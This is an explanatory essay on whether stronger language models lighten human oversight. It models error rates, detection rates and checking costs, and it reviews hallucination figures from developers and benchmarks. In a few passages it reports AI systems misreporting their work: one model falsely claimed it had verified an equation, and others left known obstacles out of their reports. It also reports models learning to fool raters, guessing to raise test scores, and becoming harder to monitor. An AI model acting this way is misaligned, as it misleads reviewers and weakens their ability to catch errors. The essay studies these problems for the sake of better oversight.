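# Whether stronger language models reduce the burden of human oversight

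## The claim that stronger models need less human checking

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, after training on very large collections of writing. People use them to draft legal memos, write software, summarise research and answer medical questions. The models make mistakes, so someone usually has to check their output before anyone acts on it. AI companies and some researchers expect models to need less checking as they improve. Critics expect the remaining mistakes to be the ones people are worst at finding. Both could be right, and whether people are better off depends on the size of each effect.

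Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether a client may end a commercial lease early. The model returns a four-page memo that cites six court decisions, quotes a clause of the lease and gives the last date on which the client can serve notice. The lawyer confirms that each decision exists, reads enough of it to see whether it supports the point, compares the quoted clause with the lease and recalculates the date. Then the lawyer corrects the memo, rejects it or sends it on.

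Some faults in such a memo are much easier to find than others. If one of the decisions does not exist, a lawyer can find that out in a minute by searching a legal database. If a decision is real but narrower than the memo suggests, only someone who reads the judgment will notice. The client may also have signed a later amendment that lengthens the notice period. If the memo leaves it out, the notice date will be wrong even if every citation is sound, and the lawyer will see nothing in the memo that suggests checking for an amendment. A client who relies on that date will serve notice too late and owe another year's rent.

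The lawyer here is doing human oversight, which means checking a model's output, and correcting or rejecting it, before anyone relies on it. *Humans in the Loop*, by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), discusses a wider class of "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which people and algorithms together make decisions that affect human lives, from drone strikes to cancer diagnosis. Oversight is the checking part of these systems. The reviewer is whoever does the checking, whether a user, an editor, a professional or a rater paid by a developer.

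The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong, or the share of individual claims if those are counted instead. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer recognises as wrong, and a missed error is a wrong output that the reviewer accepts. If ten memos in a hundred are wrong and the lawyer spots seven of them, the error rate is 10%, the detection rate is 70% and there are three missed errors. The oversight burden is the human time spent checking plus the harm from missed errors.

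People miss errors in ordinary professional work. Literary Hub's *Why can't human editors identify AI?* recounts how a writer named Preston used an AI tool to help draft a newspaper piece and didn't notice that the draft contained language from a review in the *Guardian*. Staff at the newspaper that published the piece missed it too, and a reader spotted the copying after publication. The copying made the draft unfit to print under Preston's name, even if everything in the copied passage was true.

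A hallucination is a plausible statement from a model that is false or has no support. Prospect's *When AI thinks you're dead* gives two examples from ChatGPT. It cited academic papers that do not exist, which students then asked librarians to find, and its biographies of the article's writer repeatedly added a false master's degree, usually from Harvard. The writer had taught at Harvard, so the degree was a natural guess, and a stranger would have had little reason to doubt it. The media-law blog Inforrm (2025) notes that some hallucinations are easier to spot than others, and recommends guarding against invented references by never citing a source without having consulted it. That works, but the reviewer then has to do much of the reading that the model was supposed to save.

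Human checking also affects how developers train models. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. In training on human ratings, raters choose the better of two answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict those choices, and that model's score serves as the reward. In other training, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Paid raters are reviewers too, and when they prefer an answer without noticing its error, they reward the error and training makes similar answers more likely.

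### Four claims on the optimistic side

The case for less checking has four parts, which different people have put forward for different purposes:

- Stronger models make fewer errors, so there is less for a reviewer to find and fix.
- Stronger models give usable signals of doubt, so a reviewer can go straight to the weak parts.
- Stronger models can put their claims in a form that people can check, with a source to look up, a test to run or a proof that a computer can verify.
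- The errors that stronger models still make are humanlike errors, meaning mistakes of a kind, and in a place, that people also tend to make, so reviewers recognise them.

Any of these can hold while the others fail. A model might be wrong less often and give no hint of when.

AI companies make the claim about fewer errors most openly when they launch a model. In its launch statement for *Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic reported that users were handing over coding work that "previously needed close supervision". Its page for the next version, *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes praise from a legal customer, who linked the model's improved accuracy to how much attorney work a firm could hand off "with confidence". In September 2026, OpenAI told customers in its launch statement for *GPT-6 Astra* that they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence", and reported a lower hallucination rate than for its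 previous model.

Stronger models are supposed to need less human checking partly because they check their own work before a person sees it. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as doing this. According to the newsletter report *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the company later advised developers to drop checking instructions written for earlier models, because the instructions made Claude Opus 5 check too much.

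These are sales statements, and the seller picks which customers to quote. "Confidence" also describes how the person delegating feels. A lawyer who trusts the memos more will spend less time checking them, whether or not they have become more accurate. Even if the error rate does fall, to one memo in fifty for example, a lawyer who cannot tell which memo is wrong has to read all fifty or risk missing the error.

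Models' warnings about their own uncertainty are meant to show reviewers where to check. Hill's *Claude Opus 4.8 catches four times more of its own coding mistakes* reports Anthropic's statement that the model is more willing to flag the parts of a task it is unsure about. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Debuts Claude Opus 4.8, Teases Upcoming Launch of Mythos-Class Models* quotes praise for the same model for pointing out problems in an analysis that other models "left to the users to catch". In OpenAI's statement, Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey credits Astra with exposing unsupported assumptions in legal work. Such warnings help a reviewer only if they point to actual errors. In a contract review, for example, a warning about the wrong clause could take up ten minutes of a lawyer's time and draw attention away from an incorrect notice date.

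The claim about checkable output has the most developed argument, though its best-known proponents were writing about something else. Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI on alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of formal problems has solutions that are quick to check but very slow to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a professional match even if they could never play at that level, and buyers can compare phones that they could not build. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike applied this to oversight and concluded that a person who moves into the evaluator's role has the easier job.

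Leike also listed exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Output designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest output. It is also unclear how much easier evaluation is than production when the evaluator gets no feedback from the world, for example when a reviewer must judge a program without running it. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, granted that alignment research might be easier to evaluate than to produce but argued that evaluating it is still difficult.

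In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks along the same line. Sudoku is at one end because a finished grid takes moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers is in the middle because checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. At the other end are tasks that take longer to check than to do, such as writing an essay full of factual statements. The lawyer's memo is closer to the essay than to the Sudoku. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key for a mathematics problem or a thorough set of tests for a program.

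Both arguments compare checking a piece of work with doing it, which gives a reason to delegate to a model but does not show that a strong model's work takes less checking than a weak model's. The six decisions in the memo take just as long to read whichever model cited them. The arguments would also have to show that better models supply more of the material that makes checking easy. OpenAI did something of this sort at the Astra launch, when it published proofs of two results about prime numbers along with materials for verifying them, but few lawyers will ever get a proof with a memo.

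According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, because any quick and reliable check can serve as a reward. Wei therefore expects models to become much stronger at verifiable tasks than at others. Wei does not draw a conclusion about oversight, but if this expectation is right, errors will disappear soonest from the work that was already easiest to check and will linger in work like the memo.

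The claim about humanlike errors is inferred from two premises. The first is that people are good at spotting human mistakes. Doctorow (2024), a critic of AI, supports this premise in *"Humans in the loop" must detect the hardest-to-spot errors, at superhuman speed*, writing that someone who supervises a human finds most errors comparatively easy to spot. The second is that models err more like people as they improve. Doctorow believes the reverse about AI errors in general, as does the radiologist Curtis Langlotz about systems that read medical images. Smithsonian Magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* reports his view that these systems will make some mistakes that humans would not, even where they are more reliable on average. Langlotz was not discussing language models, so his remark doesn't establish what kinds of errors they make in memos.

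### The opposing claim

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology activist, wrote the most widely read version of the opposing claim. It contains two arguments that are better considered separately.

Doctorow argued that reviewing code is harder than writing it, and harder still when the code is usually fine, because the reviewer has to stay alert for rare errors that appear at unpredictable moments. Doctorow compared the job to that of a driving instructor, who must be ready at every second to correct someone else's driving. On this argument, a better model makes the reviewer worse at catching errors, even if the errors themselves do not change.

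The other argument is that a language model's errors look like the truth. A model produces the most probable continuation of a text, so when it is wrong, it tends to be wrong in the most probable way. Doctorow's example is "huggingface-cli", a software library that did not exist but that models kept referring to in code. The real library would have had that name if programmers named things consistently. A security researcher published a harmless package under the invented name, and numerous companies built it into their software because their reviewers had seen nothing odd.

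Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes a reviewer who sees no obvious trace of the error and senses nothing wrong, so nothing prompts a review. The essay partly exempts experts, because a physician can usually tell when a recommendation is clinically implausible, while a user without training has no such standard for judging the output. The lawyer with the lease is an expert and would probably notice a misstatement of basic property law, but that expertise does not reveal that this client signed an amendment.

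Training on human ratings is another reason to doubt that stronger models need less checking. A commenter in the forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that selecting for work that looks promising to a human reviewer also selects for work that fools the reviewer. Leike accepted the point about ratings in the otherwise optimistic 2022 essay, writing that models would at some point learn to fool their human evaluators. Of the opposing arguments, this one bears most directly on progress because it gives a reason for errors to become harder to see as training goes on, whereas Doctorow's point about probable-looking errors applies to weak and strong language models alike.

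Some objections to human checking concern the amount of work rather than its difficulty. The software researcher Martin Monperrus, writing about the large number of machine-written scientific papers, advises, "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". In 2025, for example, the publisher Hearst put out a summer reading guide recommending books that did not exist. Doctorow, in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, noted that one freelance writer was responsible for practically all of the 64-page insert, work that would once have occupied dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. Checking time fell at Hearst because nobody had paid for the checking, so a drop in hours is poor evidence that a model needs less checking.

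Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, replied to Doctorow that humans were wildly imperfect before AI too, and that people dealt with it. His reply is fair but limited. Partners also overlook errors in junior associates' memos, and it is more useful to compare a model's work with those memos than with a perfect one. Downes also questioned whether the person in the loop will be willing or able to overrule the computer.

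### Why the net effect matters

The optimists mostly discuss the error rate, while the critics mostly discuss the detection rate. Both rates can fall at once, and a fall in either one alone does not show whether the oversight burden has grown or shrunk.

Suppose an older model writes a hundred memos and gets twenty wrong, fifteen obviously and five subtly. The lawyer catches only the obvious errors, so the detection rate is 75% and five errors are missed. If a newer model makes only the five subtle errors, the detection rate drops to zero, but the lawyer still misses five errors and the clients are no worse off. If it makes only two subtle errors, the detection rate is again zero and the clients are better off. But suppose the newer model makes eight errors, three of them obvious, and the lawyer has found so few errors in recent months that they have started skimming and miss all eight. The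 error rate has then fallen from 20% to 8%, while the number of missed errors has risen from five to eight.

The claim that "the remaining errors are harder to detect" can mean two things. One is that the easy errors are gone and the hard ones are left, which is harmless in itself. The other is that reviewers now miss errors they would once have caught, because the errors are better hidden or because the reviewers have stopped looking, and this can cancel the gain from a lower error rate. Critics seldom say which they mean, and only measuring how well reviewers detect errors can distinguish the two.

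OpenAI has reported a similar combination in a related field, the use of automated monitors to read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company judged GPT-6 Astra better behaved than its predecessor but also harder to monitor.

The burden of oversight also includes the time spent checking. In any of these examples, the lawyer might spend a full day or only an hour on the hundred memos. The shorter reading may be a sensible response to a better model, or it may be why eight errors got through. No one can tell which without weighing the lawyer's time against the losses from missed errors, such as a year of unwanted rent.

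## How to calculate the burden of checking

Weighing a lawyer's checking time against the errors that get through requires five quantities. N is the number of outputs, such as the memos a firm commissions in a year. The error rate is e and the detection rate is d. Each check takes t minutes on average, and each missed error does harm h.

Out of N outputs, N × e are wrong. The reviewer recognises a share d of those and accepts the rest, so the number of missed errors is:

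N × e × (1 − d)

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use the same expression for a single task, where the final result is wrong only if the model errs and the person fails to notice. A reviewer who checks everything also spends N × t minutes. To add the two parts together, we can measure harm in minutes too, as the working time it would take to put the mistake right or to earn what it cost. The total burden is then:

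N × t + N × e × (1 − d) × h

Suppose a lawyer reviews 100 short memos at 10 minutes each. 10% of the memos contain an error, the lawyer catches 70% of the errors, and each missed error takes ten hours to undo (h = 600 minutes). Checking takes 1,000 minutes and undoing the three missed errors takes 1,800, so the total burden is 2,800 minutes. When a missed error leads to an injury or a wrongful conviction, the choice of h is a moral judgement, and people who agree on every other number may still disagree about the total.

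The formula leaves out the time spent repairing the errors the reviewer catches, which also shrinks as the error rate falls. It also leaves out false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that a reviewer who rejected everything would detect every error. Two detection rates are therefore comparable only if the reviewers wrongly reject about the same share of sound work.

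### The break-even condition

Write e₁ and d₁ for the older model's error and detection rates, and e₂ and d₂ for the newer model's. If the number of outputs stays the same, missed errors fall only if:

e₂ × (1 − d₂) < e₁ × (1 − d₁)

Suppose the newer model lowers the error rate from 10% to 4%, but the lawyer catches 50% of errors instead of 70%. The number of errors that reach clients falls from three to two per hundred memos, even though the lawyer has become worse at spotting them. To cancel the gain, the lawyer would have to miss three of the four errors, a detection rate of 25%.

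If the new model's error rate is low enough, fewer errors will be missed even if the reviewer catches none of them. The new rate of missed errors, e₂ × (1 − d₂), cannot exceed e₂, so if e₂ is below the old rate, e₁ × (1 − d₁), the new rate must be too. In the example, that threshold is 3%. With a model that gets 2% of memos wrong, the lawyer could send out every memo unread and still pass on two errors per hundred instead of three.

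The threshold depends on how well the lawyer checked the older model's memos. If the lawyer had caught 95% of the errors, only 0.5% of memos would have gone out wrong, and the newer model would need an error rate of 0.5% or less to match that without review. A drop in attention therefore does more harm when the reviewer was careful to begin with.

Error rates and detection rates may also move together, because people tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the experiment that first measured this, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Even so, the number of missed targets per hundred searches fell from 3.5 to 0.3. Inattention could not have reversed this result, because even people who missed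 every target at the lower rate would have missed only one per hundred searches.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons of this kind. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably decline. The smaller studies reported larger shifts towards "absent", so the pooled estimate of that shift may be too high. The targets were visible things such as letters, weapons in luggage and signs of disease in scans, whereas a reader cannot see a missing lease amendment by looking at the memo that omits it.

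### Cost per error and total cost

The time a reviewer spends for each error caught is the total checking time divided by the number of errors caught. This equals t/(e × d), where t is the time per check, e is the error rate and d is the share of errors the reviewer detects. If each check takes 10 minutes, the reviewer spends about 143 minutes per error caught when the error rate is 10% and the detection rate is 70%, and 1,000 minutes when the rates are 2% and 50%.

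The total burden of checking a hundred memos has dropped from 2,800 minutes to 1,600, counting each missed error as 600 minutes. Reviewing the memos still takes 1,000 minutes, but missed errors have fallen from three to one. The reviewer now finds only one mistake in that time, so each error found takes seven times as long as before.

Software managers faced the same problem before language models. *Software Quality Metrics* (Jones, 2012) concludes that cost per defect "penalizes quality". In its example, each round of testing costs $2,000 to prepare and run, and each bug takes five hours to repair. When the number of bugs found in a round falls from 50 to one, the total cost falls from about $20,900 to $2,379, but the cost per bug rises from about $419 to $2,379.

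Time per error caught is still useful for deciding whether to check at all. Checking one memo takes t minutes and prevents, on average, e × d × h minutes of harm, so it is worthwhile only if the time per error caught, t/(e × d), is less than h. If h is 600 minutes, the lawyer should check the older model's memos, at 143 minutes per error caught, but could stop checking the newer model's, at 1,000. Without checks on the newer model, two errors get through and the burden is 1,200 minutes instead of 1,600. If a missed error caused 6,000 minutes of harm, the lawyer should go on checking.

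Careful checking also becomes more expensive as errors become rarer. Yin and colleagues considered reviewers whose pay rises with the accuracy of the finished work and who put in only as much effort as that pay justifies. When the model is nearly always right, they earn almost as much by accepting everything as by checking carefully. If pay is proportional to accuracy, the minimum pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows in proportion to 1/e, where e is the model's error rate, so halving the error rate doubles that minimum. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the tasks and paying reviewers a bonus for correcting them.

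### When reviewers choose how long to check

A reviewer who checks for longer usually finds more errors, but the examples so far have treated checking time and detection as separate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a reviewer checks. In its main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to undo if the reviewer misses it. Each extra minute of checking is less likely to turn up an error than the one before, and the reviewer stops when another minute would save less than a minute of later work on average.

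With these numbers, checking is worthwhile only while the error rate is above about 0.85%. At an error rate of 10%, the best choice is to check for about 12 minutes, which catches some 92% of errors. At 2%, the best choice is about four minutes, which catches some 58%. In both cases about 0.85 errors per hundred outputs get through. The better model therefore saves time but doesn't improve quality until the error rate falls below 0.85% and the reviewer stops checking. This means a steep fall in detection can result from a sensible decision. The constant rate of missed errors depends on the assumed link between time and detection, and it did not hold when Lijo tried other curves.

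The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. Suppose the reviewer believes the rate is a tenth of its true value. If the true rate is above 8.5%, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per output but lets through ten times as many errors. Net of the time saved, the total burden still rises by 33.5 minutes per output. Someone who timed the work would see only the saving. Lijo's one experiment on this used an AI reviewer, so it is weak evidence about people.

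A tool can also save time while letting more errors through. In that case, Lijo divides the time saved per task by the number of extra missed errors per task to find the highest value of h at which the tool is still worthwhile. If the tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it is worthwhile only when the loss from a missed error is equivalent to less than 600 minutes.

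### More outputs, longer outputs and higher stakes

The break-even condition assumes that the number of outputs stays the same, but people ask for more outputs when they are easier to produce. In the example where missed errors fall from three to two per hundred, a 50% rise in volume brings the total number of missed errors back to its earlier level. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an agency that halves its error rate while applications triple, so it grants 50% more harmful approvals than before.

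In software, the volume of work to check has grown quickly. Programmers submit changes as "pull requests", which colleagues review before merging them into the shared code. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, reported that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026). The paper reviewed 50 documents on the subject and found that the most frequently mentioned problem was a shortage of reviewers' time.

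*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. If review still caught the same share of errors, the error rate would have to fall by about two thirds to keep the number of missed errors steady. That share probably did change, since the proportion of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68% while automated review expanded. The number of changes that each developer had to undo rose 1.4-fold while output per developer rose 1.8-fold, so these failures became more numerous but made up a smaller share of the work. This count leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

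Extra outputs can be worthwhile even if more errors are missed. If they replace work that people would have done anyway, the fair comparison is with the errors in that human work. If they are additional work, their value may exceed the harm from the missed errors.

Reviewers also respond to better models by taking on more work. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with fixed hours who can review each project thoroughly or finish more projects. As the AI model improves, the worker spends less time on each project and takes on more of them. The number of successful projects rises if the worker judges the AI model accurately, but can fall if the worker overrates it. Their equations imply that even a worker who judges it accurately will let a larger share of projects fail as it improves, up to the point where the worker stops reviewing. They assume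 that a failed project earns nothing but does no further harm. A worker who had to pay for failures would spend longer reviewing each project.

A longer output is more likely to contain an error, even when each claim is as reliable as before. If every claim has the same independent chance p of being wrong, an output with k claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% chance per claim, about 18% of 20-claim memos contain an error. If the chance per claim halves but the memos grow to 60 claims, the figure rises to about 26%. The longer memos also take more time to check. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

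The independence assumption is a simplification. Toby Ord proposed a similar rule for AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, so the chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the available success curves cannot show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern.

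Harm per missed error can also grow, because people give more important work to a model they trust. If missed errors fall from three to two but each does more than one and a half times as much harm, clients are worse off. The remaining errors may also be the more harmful ones. Three misspelt names might take half an hour to correct, while one wrong notice date costs a year's rent. The guarantee for very low error rates therefore holds only while volume and harm per error stay the same. A lawyer who stops reading memos from a model with a 2% error rate and orders three times as many will miss six errors instead of the previous three.

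### What each optimistic claim would change

The claim that stronger models make fewer errors concerns the error rate, e. Signals of doubt are meant to lower the average checking time, because the reviewer can skip outputs that carry no warning. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) reports a small test in which such signals roughly halved the share of output that needed inspection. Sources and proofs are meant to make each check quicker, raise the chance that it catches an error (d), or both. If errors are humanlike, d should also be higher.

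The table shows how an improvement of each kind would change the two invented cases above, assuming 100 memos, 10-minute checks and 600 minutes of harm per missed error.

| Change | Total burden, older model (e = 10%, d = 70%) | Total burden, newer model (e = 2%, d = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,800 minutes | 1,600 minutes |
| Error rate halves | 1,900 | 1,300 |
| Reviewer skips half the memos, none of them wrong | 2,300 | 1,100 |
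| Each check takes half as long | 2,300 | 1,100 |
| Reviewer misses half as large a share of errors | 1,900 | 1,300 |

With the older model, most of the burden comes from missed errors, so halving the error rate helps more than halving the checking time. With the newer model, most of the burden is checking time, so halving that helps more. If some of the skipped memos are wrong, the detection rate falls and the saving shrinks.

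## Falling rates of false statements

Developers have published more evidence for falling error rates than for any other way that stronger models could reduce human oversight. In most of the comparisons OpenAI has released since August 2025, the newer model makes fewer false statements than the one it replaces. The size of the improvement is harder to establish, because OpenAI has changed its tests several times and a model can reduce its errors by leaving more questions unanswered.

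### Why models state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace such answers to two stages of training.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Spelling and grammar follow recurring patterns, so the model learns them well. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that never came across someone's birthday cannot work it out from anything else it learned. But it has learned what an answer about a birthday looks like, and it produces one.

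Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has left out. When many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

The general version of the proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half false, and a sorter that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's own error rate then has a lower limit:

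error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

The middle term compares the number of possible valid answers with the number of false ones. It is tiny for birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. So a model whose probabilities do not separate true statements from false ones will also write false ones.

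Stronger models avoid some of these errors more easily than others. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one. Counting letters follows a rule that a better model can apply, but a model can't work out an arbitrary fact this way. It must have seen the fact, look it up or decline to answer. For example, a model that has never seen the client's file can't learn of the lease amendment by reasoning.

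Kalai and colleagues think hallucination is avoidable. A simple program would never state a falsehood if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. They blame the later stage of training, and the tests that developers train towards, for how rarely models say "I don't know".

Some tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, if a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average. Abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting ignorance, earns zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstention whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where p is 1/365.

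Guessing can raise a model's test score while increasing the number of false statements it makes. Suppose two models can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that abstains on the other 40 scores 60 and makes no false statements. The model that guesses ranks higher, with an average score of 70, but makes 30 false statements on average. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests are probably training them to guess.

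The proposed remedy is to change how the main tests are scored. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer would earn one point, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right would then earn p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so an answer with a 95% chance of being right gains half a point on average, and one with an 80% chance loses a point.

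Marking of this sort discourages guesses but not confident mistakes. A model that is 98% confident in a false notice date will still state it unless the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 49 points. As training removes the guesses, confident mistakes make up a larger share of the errors left for the reviewer to find.

### Error rates in ordinary use

In August 2025, OpenAI compared four models on the kinds of questions people ask ChatGPT every day, and let the models browse the web. It measured the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one major error.

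| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Both o3 and GPT-5 thinking reason before they answer. From o3 to GPT-5 thinking, the share of wrong claims fell by about two thirds, and the share of responses with a major error fell by more than three quarters. GPT-5 thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response, against 7.7 for o3, so it did not achieve this by saying much less. The faster GPT-5 main improved less over GPT-4o, and its responses contained fewer correct claims.

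A fall this large can reduce the number of major errors that get through even if the reviewer stops checking. By the break-even rule, a reviewer who caught fewer than 78% of o3's major errors would let fewer through by accepting the same number of GPT-5 thinking responses without reading them. A reviewer who caught more than 78% would still have to check some responses to let through as few errors as before.

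The two error rates for GPT-5 thinking, 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses, look inconsistent at first. An average response contains about 7.5 claims, since 7.2 correct claims make up 95.5% of the total. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 29% of responses would contain an error (1 − 0.955^7.5), rather than the 4.8% OpenAI reported.

Part of the gap probably arises because errors cluster. A response that starts from a wrong date may make several other wrong claims that depend on it. But clustering cannot plausibly account for the whole gap. If the roughly 34 wrong claims per hundred responses all fell within 4.8 responses, each of those would contain about seven wrong claims and almost nothing correct. The gap also arises because the 4.8% counts only major errors, while the 4.5% counts every wrong claim. The share of responses with any error at all could be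 anywhere from 4.8% to about a third.

The figure a reviewer should use depends on the work. Someone who wants a rough idea of a topic can ignore a slightly wrong founding date, but a lawyer who has to correct every misquoted clause faces an error rate well above 4.8%.

OpenAI's later figures are not directly comparable with those from August. With each model, OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on the model's safety and behaviour. According to AIgazine, the card for GPT-5.2 Thinking gave rates of 0.8% for wrong claims and 5.8% for responses with a major error. The same card gave 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 thinking, which had scored 4.5% and 4.8% in August, so OpenAI had evidently changed the questions or the marking. Comparing August's 4.8% with the later 5.8% would make GPT-5.2 look worse than GPT-5, although it did better when OpenAI tested them together. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which came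 between them, did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, at 1.5% and 8.8%.

In 2026, OpenAI turned to harder material: past conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported in May that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in such conversations than GPT-5.3 Instant. On questions about medicine, law and finance, the reduction was 52.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made "slightly fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reported "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the clearest gains when the model had little time to reason. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for a smaller model, again used flagged conversations.

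A reviewer cannot use these results to estimate how often errors will occur, because OpenAI chose conversations in which errors were likely. This choice may also make new models look better than they are. If users flagged mistakes made by the older model in the comparison, the test consists of questions that model is known to have got wrong. A new model that was equally unreliable, but on different questions, would appear to have improved. OpenAI recognises the same problem in its tests of resistance to misuse, where it expected older models to do badly because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

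OpenAI also tried to predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ordinary use. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used another model to label the results. OpenAI predicted from this that the model would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.5, but played down the increase because the overall rate was very low and the labelling was less precise in this category than in others. The model may therefore invent facts more often in ordinary conversations, even though it made slightly fewer errors on the difficult ones.

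Models also make false statements about their own work, which can mislead a reviewer about what still needs checking. During internal use at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it had done neither. In coding tasks designed to provoke such reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), reports that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A Chinese report, 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), also mentioned developers' complaints of more frequent hallucinations, though complaints on the day of release are weak evidence of a trend.

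### Wrong answers and unanswered questions

OpenAI's figures leave open how often a model declined to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a company that compares AI models, takes this into account. The test consists of factual questions about business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences, which models answer without searching the web. Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

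- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an unanswered question costs nothing. This is the marking that Kalai and colleagues propose, with t set at 50%.
- The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

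The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model got right. The invented model above that guesses has an accuracy of 70%, a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstains. The one that abstains has an accuracy of 60%, a net score of 60 and a hallucination rate of zero.

Real models show the same pattern. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answers about 22% of all questions wrongly, which is about 70% of the questions it does not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it gets about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong.

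| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

(The second row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

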